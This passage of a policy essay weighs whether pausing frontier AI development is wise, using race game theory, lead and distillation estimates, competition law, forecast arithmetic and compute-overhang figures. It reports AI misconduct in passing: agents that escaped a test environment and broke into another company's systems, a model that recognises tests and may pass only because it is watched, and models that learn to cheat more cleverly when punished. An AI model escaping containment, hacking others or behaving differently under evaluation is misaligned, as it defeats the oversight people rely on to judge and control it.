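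Both were release delays, which lose a company customers but need not slow its research. Rivals can't buy access to an unreleased model, while the company's own staff can keep using it to build the next one. Delaying pretraining gives up more of the research lead, and Anthropic warned investors before its share sale that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

If one American company paused alone, another could build the decisive system first. A law could prevent this by binding every American company at once, but the gap with China would still shrink. If China built the system first, the Chinese government would have power over it instead of the American government.

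The case against one company stopping alone depends on how much safer it is than its rivals. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with an example. Suppose there is an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the decisive system quickly, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, the overall chance of a good result is about 67%, which falls to 60% if Anthropic drops out. Stopping alone therefore makes sense only if it improves everyone's odds by about seven percentage points, perhaps by persuading Congress to act. The head of every company may believe that his own is the safest, though at most one of them can be right.

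### When rivals learn from the leader

In the arithmetic so far, a rival moves at the same speed whatever the leader does. In practice, followers get some of their speed from the leader. They can hire its staff and train their own models on its models' answers, a method called distillation. If the leader pauses, it stops producing new things for them to copy.

If a rival would progress at only a fraction f of its usual pace without new work from the leader to copy, a lead of G months would last through a pause of G/f months. A nine-month lead over a rival that slowed to half speed could last up to 18 months. The rival could still copy the leader's existing work for a while, so the lead would last between nine and 18 months. On those assumptions, a one-year pause might leave the leader just ahead. Nobody has measured f, and it is probably higher for Google than for a Chinese company with fewer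 chips.

Governments can also lower f. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and that they should avoid helping China to catch up. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America simply slowed itself down. He proposed limiting chip exports and then using part of the resulting lead for safety. If America were two years ahead, he suggested, it might spend six months of that on safety, though he admitted that this might not work. A quarter of today's lead of six to 12 months would be between six weeks and three months, so Anthropic's six-week delay is at the low end of what his example would allow.

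Theft could make f much higher. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and may be able to steal the weights. If it did, the lead could vanish whether or not anyone had paused, and going faster would give China a better model.

A pause to improve security can therefore preserve more of a lead than it uses. Suppose a company is nine months ahead and a successful theft would wipe out the whole lead. A six-week delay uses 15% of it. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of theft by 15 percentage points, and a smaller reduction is enough if theft was already likely. Amodei said the two main reasons for Anthropic's delay were alignment and the security of the next model's weights. Dearnaley thinks American companies feel able to slow down partly because they have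 made distillation harder and Chinese companies have begun to fall behind. This is his own reading, but it would fit Amodei's plan to build up a lead before using it.

### Two versions of the race

Objectors often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. Unless somebody punishes cheating, an agreement to stop is stable only in the assurance game.

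Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, turned an ordinary arms race into an assurance game by adding the possibility that the weapon destroys everyone. In her example, a side loses one unit by building, and takes ten units from its rival if it builds alone. If either side builds, there is also some chance of ruin, in which both sides lose ten units. Grace calculated the payoffs for a 50% chance of ruin, and the other columns use the same rules.

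| What happens | Payoff to one side at a 10% chance of ruin | At 50% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds and its rival doesn't | 7 | −1 | −10 |
| Both build | −2 | −6 | −10.5 |
| Its rival builds and it doesn't | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Best choice | Build, whatever the rival does | Do whatever the rival does | Don't build, whatever the rival does |

With Grace's payoffs, a 45% chance of ruin turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side prefers not to build if the other doesn't. Above 90%, neither side has any reason to build. Grace said that she had made up the payoffs, and pointed out that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the price of building AI.

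*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general rule. If winning is worth W and ruin is a loss of D, a side whose rival has stopped should stop too when the chance of ruin is above W/(W + D). If ruin is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. According to Dearnaley, Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster between 15% and 25%. A mutual stop is then in Amodei's interest if ruin is more than about six times as bad as winning is good at 15%, or more than three times as bad at 25%.

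The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who is sceptical of AI safety arguments. Ash had written that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. He added that a country that has stopped can't strike back. He thought stopping made sense only if the chance of disaster was well above 50%. By the post's rule, that is true only for someone who thinks ruin is no worse than winning is good. One commenter thought some leaders might be close to that view, since anyone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has an enormous amount to gain from getting it soon.

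How bad it would be to lose affects how much each side has to trust the other, but not the threshold, because the rule concerns a rival that has already stopped. In the 50% column, a side that stops loses ten units if its rival builds, so it should stop only if it is more than 80% sure that the rival will stop too. At a 70% chance of ruin, it needs to be only about 29% sure. If defeat would be permanent, as Aschenbrenner fears, the required confidence rises. That makes checking compliance essential to an agreement, though it doesn't rule one out.

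AI companies are racing, but that doesn't prove racing is worthwhile, though many people take it as proof. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares the companies to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. The cities' hurry doesn't show whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

### What a nearer date does to the payoffs

Believing that superintelligence is close can shift the payoffs in either direction. If it arrives before the safety work is ready, the chance of ruin is higher, which moves the game to the right in the table and makes a mutual stop more attractive. But people who expect it soon are usually also more confident that someone can build it, which makes the prize seem more attainable and racing more attractive.

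*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this second effect. Two countries each choose to pause or to race, and a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. If the countries are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and both are fairly sure what the race will produce, then by the paper's formulas a mutual pause is stable once losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above 8.9 times, each country would pause even if the other raced. When uncertainty doubles, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. In this model, confidence that superintelligence is coming therefore makes a pause harder to sustain.

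The result is easy to misread, because the variable that Roussel and colleagues call technological uncertainty measures how much luck, rather than ability and effort, decides who wins. Someone can be sure that superintelligence will arrive next year and still not know which country will build it.

In the same model, a comfortable lead makes the leader more willing to pause and its rival less willing. If the leader would win 90% of the time when both countries race, and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader does best to pause even if the rival races, although this cuts its chance of winning to 67%. The rival does best to race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. Objectors are right in this case that a pause helps the rival, but the leader is still better off pausing. The rival does better to pause only when losing control is about 3.7 times as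 bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues note that each country in the model chooses only once, whereas real governments can change course as they learn more.

Agreements are easier to keep when countries choose repeatedly whether to comply. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, the Berkeley professors who defended the hardwired pause in Mint, argue that a country tempted to cheat must weigh its immediate gain against what it would lose if the agreement collapsed. This deters cheating only if the other countries have time to respond. Suppose inspectors need six months to discover cheating. A cheater that started 18 months from superintelligence would have gained six months on the others when they resumed work, but would still have a year to go, whereas one that started four months away would already have reached superintelligence. An agreement signed while superintelligence is still years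 away gives both sides better reasons to keep it, so the objection that a pause would help rivals becomes stronger the longer governments wait.

China may also want something different from AI. A reader of Moral Weights, citing recent policy documents, argued that China mostly wants cheap models in wide use and robots in its factories, and that the race to superintelligence is largely an American idea. If so, China would have less reason to break an agreement. But its companies would still copy American advances, and its government could change its mind once superintelligence looked close.

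### Stopping if the others stop

A company or country can promise to stop on condition that its rivals stop too. It loses little if they refuse, because the promise never takes effect. In an assurance game, the promise also builds some of the trust the two sides lack, since each learns that the other would prefer to stop.

In June 2026 Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did the same, so a single refusal would cancel the pledge. The Tech Trenches critic said the company would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse. Suppose five companies are each 80% likely to join, and decide independently. All five would join only 33% of the time, but a pledge that required any four to join would take effect 74% of the time. If only four joined, they would have to accept the risk that the fifth might catch up, and they could accept it more easily if the fifth was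 well behind.

Countries could make the same offer. Grace observed in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is well placed to reduce the danger, because it could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to agree. The same is true the other way round. So far neither government has offered the other a pause, though both now talk about AI safety.

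Companies that make a joint promise to pause also risk breaking competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court could see a joint halt as rivals agreeing to hold back their products. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price, and rejected its argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. A temporary halt to dangerous experiments has a better justification than a ban on price competition, but no court has ruled on such a halt. Alaga and Schuett named competition law as a main obstacle to their coordinated pausing scheme.

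There are several ways to pause despite the limits competition law puts on agreements between companies. Each company can publish its own conditions for stopping, as long as it really decides them independently. Congress can require all of them to stop, which needs no agreement between companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and those who follow them gain some protection from competition lawsuits. A company that cites competition law as its reason for not stopping could ask for that approval.

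### Whether winning would be a win

Advocates of a pause also dispute the value of being first. Grace wrote in Time that in a classic arms race somebody can get ahead and win, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Moral Weights makes a similar point about the American atomic bomb programme in the Second World War, which supporters of racing often cite. The bomb endangered the people it was used against, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would also endanger the country that built it first.

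This is a strong reason for both sides to stop, but a weaker one for one side to stop alone. If a rival builds the system anyway, the side that stopped would share in any ruin. In Grace's 50% column, that side loses ten units by stopping and six by building. Stopping alone is better in that game only if the chance of ruin is above 90%, or if stopping makes the rival more careful.

Grace thinks the second possibility is more important than people assume. In a more detailed model, she gave one side many reasons to race. An uncontrolled AGI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, the rival was spending nothing on safety and was more likely to misuse a victory, and putting everything into safety cut the first side's chance of winning from 50% to zero. The best choice was still to put everything into safety, because half of that work also made the rival's AI safer, which outweighed the lost chance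 of winning. Grace doubts her models are very good, and claims only that they make the case for racing far from obvious.

Her result depends on the rival using the safety work, and some of the friends she argued with doubted that the rival would. A company can publish its methods, but a rival in a hurry may skip any that slow it down.

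## Is it too late to pause?

A pause that bound every rival could still come too late. People who say this may mean any of four things:

- Somebody has already built the dangerous models, or worked out how to build them.
- AI is speeding up its own development, and nobody can stop it any more.
- A pause agreed now would take effect only after somebody had built the decisive system, meaning the one that determines who or what controls the future.
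- Governments had a chance to stop AI and have lost it.

A pause could be too late in one of these senses and in good time in the others.

### Do the dangerous models already exist?

In September 2026, the columnist Mohamed Chebaro asked in *Man versus machine in the age of AI* whether the wake-up call had come too late and whether people might become victims of machines "that have already been built". In November, after Lifland wrote that humanity might lose control within 3 to 12 months, a commentator who posts as "janus" asked, "what if we already lost control 3 months ago?" Mowshowitz quotes the exchange. Amodei had written in January that the recipe for powerful AI was simple.

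The claim about models would be true if an existing model could do irreversible harm without further training and its developer could no longer shut it down. OpenAI's agents met part of this condition in July, when they escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. But in September OpenAI halted training and tool use for its most capable models, and as far as outsiders know, nothing stopped it from doing so. Nobody can rule out what janus suggested, because a hidden copy could go undetected. It would be just as hard to rule out next year, whatever happened in between, so it is a poor guide to whether a pause is worthwhile.

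The claim about methods would be true if a group could build the decisive system from published knowledge and equipment it could easily get. The obstacle today is equipment, because a training run like Astra's uses more than 100,000 chips for months. That obstacle will shrink as training becomes more efficient.

If either claim is true, a pause in training is the wrong remedy. Governments would instead have to shut down existing models, as Stop AI wants, and they could not recall any that people had already downloaded. Existing models would also keep improving during an ordinary pause. The AI researcher Nora Belrose pointed out in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a language model does much better when it can try many ideas, compare them and check its own work, and that better hardware makes this cheaper. Still, a pause would prevent any extra danger from the next models, and most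 of the total danger could come from them.

### Has AI started something nobody can stop?

After METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo wrote that the "intelligence explosion", AI self-improvement that continues to superintelligence, seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. Cotra thinks a dramatic acceleration is already under way. Neither says it can't be stopped. Kokotajlo's group assumed in its forecast that nobody would deliberately slow AI by much, and it asked for a pause in the same post.

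Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in September that an AI slowdown will not happen, according to Business Today's *Machine vs. man*. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would buy fewer of them in a slowdown. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", but Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in the same post he urged the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable.

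The evidence that an acceleration has begun is mixed. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI published richer data than METR could, and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Anthropic's models may really be improving faster, or one company's scores may be misleading.

Nothing published so far shows that people can't stop AI development. METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and The Indian Express reports that human researchers remain in control. Even if progress compounds, it can still depend on chips, electricity and staff that a company can withdraw. Mowshowitz found METR's report grim but still wrote, "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop."

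It would become too late to pause if AI systems kept doing research after their owners cut off their computing power, for instance by using rented or stolen machines. It could also become too late if a company relied on AI so heavily for security and monitoring that switching it off would leave its systems unprotected. A company could test for this reliance by withdrawing its best internal models for a week and seeing what stopped working.

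### Would the pause take effect too late?

Belrose argued in 2023 that nobody was likely to persuade every government to pause, and that this was even less plausible if AGI was only three to ten years away. Three years had passed by September 2026. If governments had opened treaty talks when she wrote and moved as fast as they did on the Montreal Protocol, the first limits would have applied from April 2026. She had other reasons for opposing a pause, so this doesn't refute her, but it does show how a forecast can discourage people from starting something they would have had time to finish.

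Nobody knows when the decisive system will arrive, so forecasters can only estimate the probability that it is too late to pause. If a pause takes 18 months to arrange, a forecaster who thinks the system is equally likely to arrive in one, two, four or ten years would put that probability at 25%. A forecaster who thinks the early dates are more likely would generally put it higher.

| Decisive system arrives in | First forecaster | Second forecaster | A pause that needs 18 months |
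|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 50% | Starts 6 months too late |
| 2 years | 25% | 25% | Starts 6 months before |
| 4 years | 25% | 15% | Starts two and a half years before |
| 10 years | 25% | 10% | Starts eight and a half years before |
| **Chance that the pause is in time** | **75%** | **50%** | |

The second forecaster's median is between one and two years, about as short as published forecasts get. Even so, the pause is as likely as not to be in time. A crude pause that took three months would be in time in every case. A treaty that took 30 months would be in time in 50% of cases for the first forecaster and 25% for the second.

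Waiting a year before deciding also makes the total 30 months, so it lowers the chances by the same amount. If the year passes and nothing has arrived, the second forecaster will rule out the one-year case, recalculate, and get 50% again. Waiting will then seem harmless, but only because the forecaster has survived a year with an even chance of disaster.

It is too late to pause only if advanced AI is nearly certain to arrive before a pause could start. Published forecasts don't put the probability that high. The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028, which leaves a 35% to 65% chance that such AI comes later or never. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, which leaves a two-in-three chance that it takes longer or never arrives.

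### Has the political chance gone?

Chebaro wrote that the technology industry had "clearly become too big to fail and too big to slow down", because a slowdown would disrupt the whole infrastructure boom. He also thought the risks would lead governments to push ahead, since a dangerous technology is also a powerful one. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* answers a related objection, that the United States and China are too afraid of falling behind each other to sustain a pause.

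Political events that month only partly support Chebaro. According to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, Trump called the warnings a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said the industry could regulate itself. But House Democrats demanded that Congress cancel a recess to pass AI rules, and Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed making companies build a "kill switch" into their models. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reported that in Britain the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, defined as "a system that could disempower state authorities". Democrats then won control of Congress in the US elections.

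An official's refusal to pause AI shows what that official wants now, but it would be too late only if something kept later governments from changing their minds, such as armies that could not function without the newest models. The clearest evidence that it is too late would be a major AI disaster after which no government restricted AI. Wesley Holliday, one of the designers of the hardwired pause, told Nautilus that political will is possibly the hardest part of the plan, but that it could change within months if cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure.

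Common Dreams also quotes a gloomier prediction, that governments will do nothing until AI starts killing people. If that is right, the political chance to pause has yet to come, and it may come only after the decisive system has been built. Governments could reduce this risk by drafting the necessary orders now, so that they are ready if a disaster happens.

### How a pause can come too early

The opposite objection is that an early pause would be wasted or make matters worse. Belrose's essay was part of a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do the most good they can. Everyone involved thought AI was dangerous. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, many participants had signed the letter asking for a simple six-month pause, but the organisers found nobody to defend one. A common complaint was that companies would need more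 than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway.

The other complaint was that a pause would create a compute overhang. Belrose noted that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Most proposals for a pause would let this continue, so the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

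Suppose a company can afford a training run of size 1 today, and cheaper hardware is the only thing that changes. Without a pause, it would build models of size 2, 4 and 8 over the next seven and a half years, and could find and fix problems in each. After a ten-year pause, it could go straight from 1 to 16. If AI becomes dangerous at size 8, the company would pass that level without any experience of models of size 2 or 4.

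In the same example, if the dangerous size is 32, the company reaches it in twelve and a half years with or without the ten-year pause, because by then it can afford a run of that size either way. If the dangerous size is 8, the pause delays the company by two and a half years, from year seven and a half to year ten. When hardware is the only limit, AI arrives on its original date or when the pause ends, whichever is later, so a pause that ends before the original date causes no delay.

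Companies need experiments and new ideas as well as hardware, so a real pause would delay AI by more than this. Gan's year-long stop delays arrival by about five months. But companies also spend more every year, so the jump in run size after a pause is larger than Belrose's figures imply. The table gives the size of the largest run companies can afford when a pause ends, as a multiple of the largest they could afford when it began.

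| Length of pause | Hardware gets cheaper, spending stays flat (doubles every 2.5 years) | Companies' stock of chips doubles every year | Computing doubles every six months, as Gan assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.15 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 1 year | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 years | 2.3 | 8 | 64 |

At the rate Belrose used, a six-month pause leaves a trivial overhang, but at recent rates of spending even a one-year pause could leave a large one if companies kept buying.

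One reply is that a pause can also cover hardware. The hardwired plan would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models, and Sanders's bill would stop companies from filling new American data centres with chips. Another reply is that governments can release the stored computing power slowly. Belrose doubted that they would. She expected the end of a pause to become a culture war issue with little connection to safety research, and thought the pause would have to end once countries that had not paused caught up. Her prediction fits a pause in a few Western countries better than one that includes China.

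Belrose also assumed that progress would be gradual by default, and that a pause would replace many small steps with one large one. That was reasonable in 2023. If METR is right about Anthropic, the small steps may be ending anyway, and the choice is between a sudden jump soon and one later. If OpenAI's data is more typical, her point still holds.

Her other worry was that safety research would stall, because researchers need advanced models to test their ideas on. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and in her view their theories did little good and some harm. Amodei now says much the same about the models of 2023. But Belrose thought that developers could already align GPT-4 "pretty well", which would have left little to learn from it, and nobody claims that the agents that attacked Hugging Face are well aligned. A pause today would therefore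 give researchers far more to work on than a pause in 2023 would have. Belrose also thought that training would almost surely remove a secret plan to harm people. Several readers disputed this in the comments, and Christiano has given a reason to doubt it, which is that models punished for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

### Does any date escape both objections?

Some participants in the 2023 debate favoured what Astral Codex Ten calls a surgical pause. The leading developers would stop just before AI became dangerous, when research on it is most useful, and restart just before their rivals caught up. If China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last just under two years. On Amodei's estimate of the present lead, it would usually last less than six to 12 months.

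A surgical pause requires knowing when the danger begins and how large the lead is. Its advocates therefore recommend being very conservative about both, which means stopping earlier and for a shorter time. But in the forecasters' example, the four possible dates are spread over nine years. A one-year pause beginning in month 18 would come too late for the one-year case. If an overhang cancelled all delay beyond the end of the pause, the pause would delay only the two-year case, by six months.

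Bostrom proposes pausing after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely, to avoid having to guess when it will arrive. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In several of his scenarios, it is best to speed up before the pause. In one, AGI would normally take five years, and the best course is to launch it after 1.3 years. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summed up the idea in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) by saying that pausing might make sense at the very end, "but it's risky".

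Whether Bostrom's date for a pause is too late depends on when the decisive moment comes. If it comes when a company releases the system to the world, there is still time to stop after training. If it comes when the system starts work on its own successor, or escapes during testing, a pause before release is too late. The companies already use their newest models internally for months, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and doubts he will reach 65 if the race continues, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom said in reply to readers that he would not claim that counting only the interests of people now alive is the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered.

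Bostrom also suggests letting tests decide when to launch, instead of fixing a date. In his model, researchers test the finished system every time their work has cut its risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's current risk, so a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe has an 80% chance of failing. The company launches after enough passes and keeps reducing the risk after failures. Testing leads to earlier launches when the system is safe and later ones when it isn't, which a date chosen in advance can't do.

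The tests are poor at distinguishing a moderate risk from a low one. If somebody starts out thinking that a system is equally likely to carry an 80% risk or a 10% risk, one pass raises the probability of the safer version to 82%. If the choice is between a 20% risk and a 10% risk, one pass raises it only to 53%, and many people would find a 20% risk intolerable. A system that can recognise a test, as Astra can about half the time, might also pass only because it knows it is being tested. Bostrom adds that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

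Any single date is open to at least one of the two objections. Mowshowitz writes that a plan is not good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. A pause that officials can start quickly and must review at fixed intervals would come closest to meeting both conditions. If the forecasters' pause took six months to start instead of 18, it would be in time in all four cases, even if officials first waited up to six months for better evidence. Waiting the full six months would leave no margin.

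### From "it may fail" to "do not try"

Suppose a pause has only a one-in-three chance of working. Those odds are a reason not to try only if the downsides of trying outweigh the value of that chance. People who object that it is too late usually leave out this comparison. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) concedes that slowing innovation will be hard, both practically and politically, but still calls it the right decision.

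A pause that starts too late wastes effort, but one that starts in time and backfires can do real damage. If the decisive system arrives before the pause starts, no work has been stopped, so the attempt leaves no overhang and gives no rival an advantage. Companies might, however, rush to finish training before a deadline they could see coming. Belrose expected a pause in a few Western countries to backfire by driving the least cautious researchers to laboratories elsewhere and encouraging illegal projects that cared little about safety.

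The following figures are invented to show which quantities matter. The second forecaster gives a pause a 50% chance of being in time. Suppose a pause in time has a 60% chance of working, which cuts the probability of catastrophe by ten percentage points, and a 40% chance of backfiring, which raises it by five. Suppose also that a late pause raises it by one point because companies rushed.

- If the pause is in time, the average gain is 6 − 2 = 4 points.
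- If the pause is late, the loss is 1 point.
- Before anyone knows which will happen, the expected gain is half of 4 minus half of 1, or 1.5 points.

For the first forecaster, who gives a pause a 75% chance of coming in time, the expected gain is 2.75 points. A nearer date shrinks the gain, but a more harmful backfire most easily makes it negative. At the second forecaster's odds, trying to pause becomes a mistake if a backfire adds more than 12.5 points. People who oppose a pause because it is too late would do better to argue, as Belrose did, that a pause would be dangerous.

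A pause that misses one milestone can still come before the next, though opponents also tend to treat a late or partial slowdown as worthless. In Gan's 18-month scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A halt in month 14 would come more than a year after the acceleration began but before most of the danger.

A partial slowdown is harder to evaluate. If a rule halved the speed of progress from month 18, it would add nothing in the one-year case, six months in the two-year case, two and a half years in the four-year case, and eight and a half years in the ten-year case. If the four cases are equally likely, the average delay is almost three years, but about three quarters of it comes from the ten-year case, when people least need more time.

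The value of a slowdown also depends on how people use the time. Amodei wrote in September that AI would still appear to advance quickly after a slowdown, and that people had to use the extra time wisely, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. David Krueger thinks that slowing down isn't enough, and that extinction would then be "just a matter of time", as Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*. Even a few months have value if safety work makes progress in that time, but otherwise Krueger is right that a slowdown only postpones the danger. The Week reported that Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk that AI kills everyone at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that he expects either one to reduce it.

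A pause could also fail by becoming permanent. In the 2023 debate Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) pointed to supposedly temporary bans that became permanent, such as those on above-ground nuclear tests and various kinds of genetic engineering. He expected an indefinite AI pause either to collapse, releasing its overhang all at once, or to need ever harsher enforcement. Belrose thought a treaty strong enough to succeed would involve some degree of global tyranny. The policy researcher David Manheim replied that most treaties do some good even when they fall short, and that none has yet led to tyranny.

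Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought it was silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or not working. When he entered drastic limits on computing into an online forecasting tool, he could delay transformative AI from 2040 to 2070 at most. He did worry about a world that never gets AI, and gave such a world a better than 50% chance of being dead or in steep decline within a century, compared with a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. He still thought short, carefully designed pauses could make AI much more likely to go well without adding much to the danger of decline.
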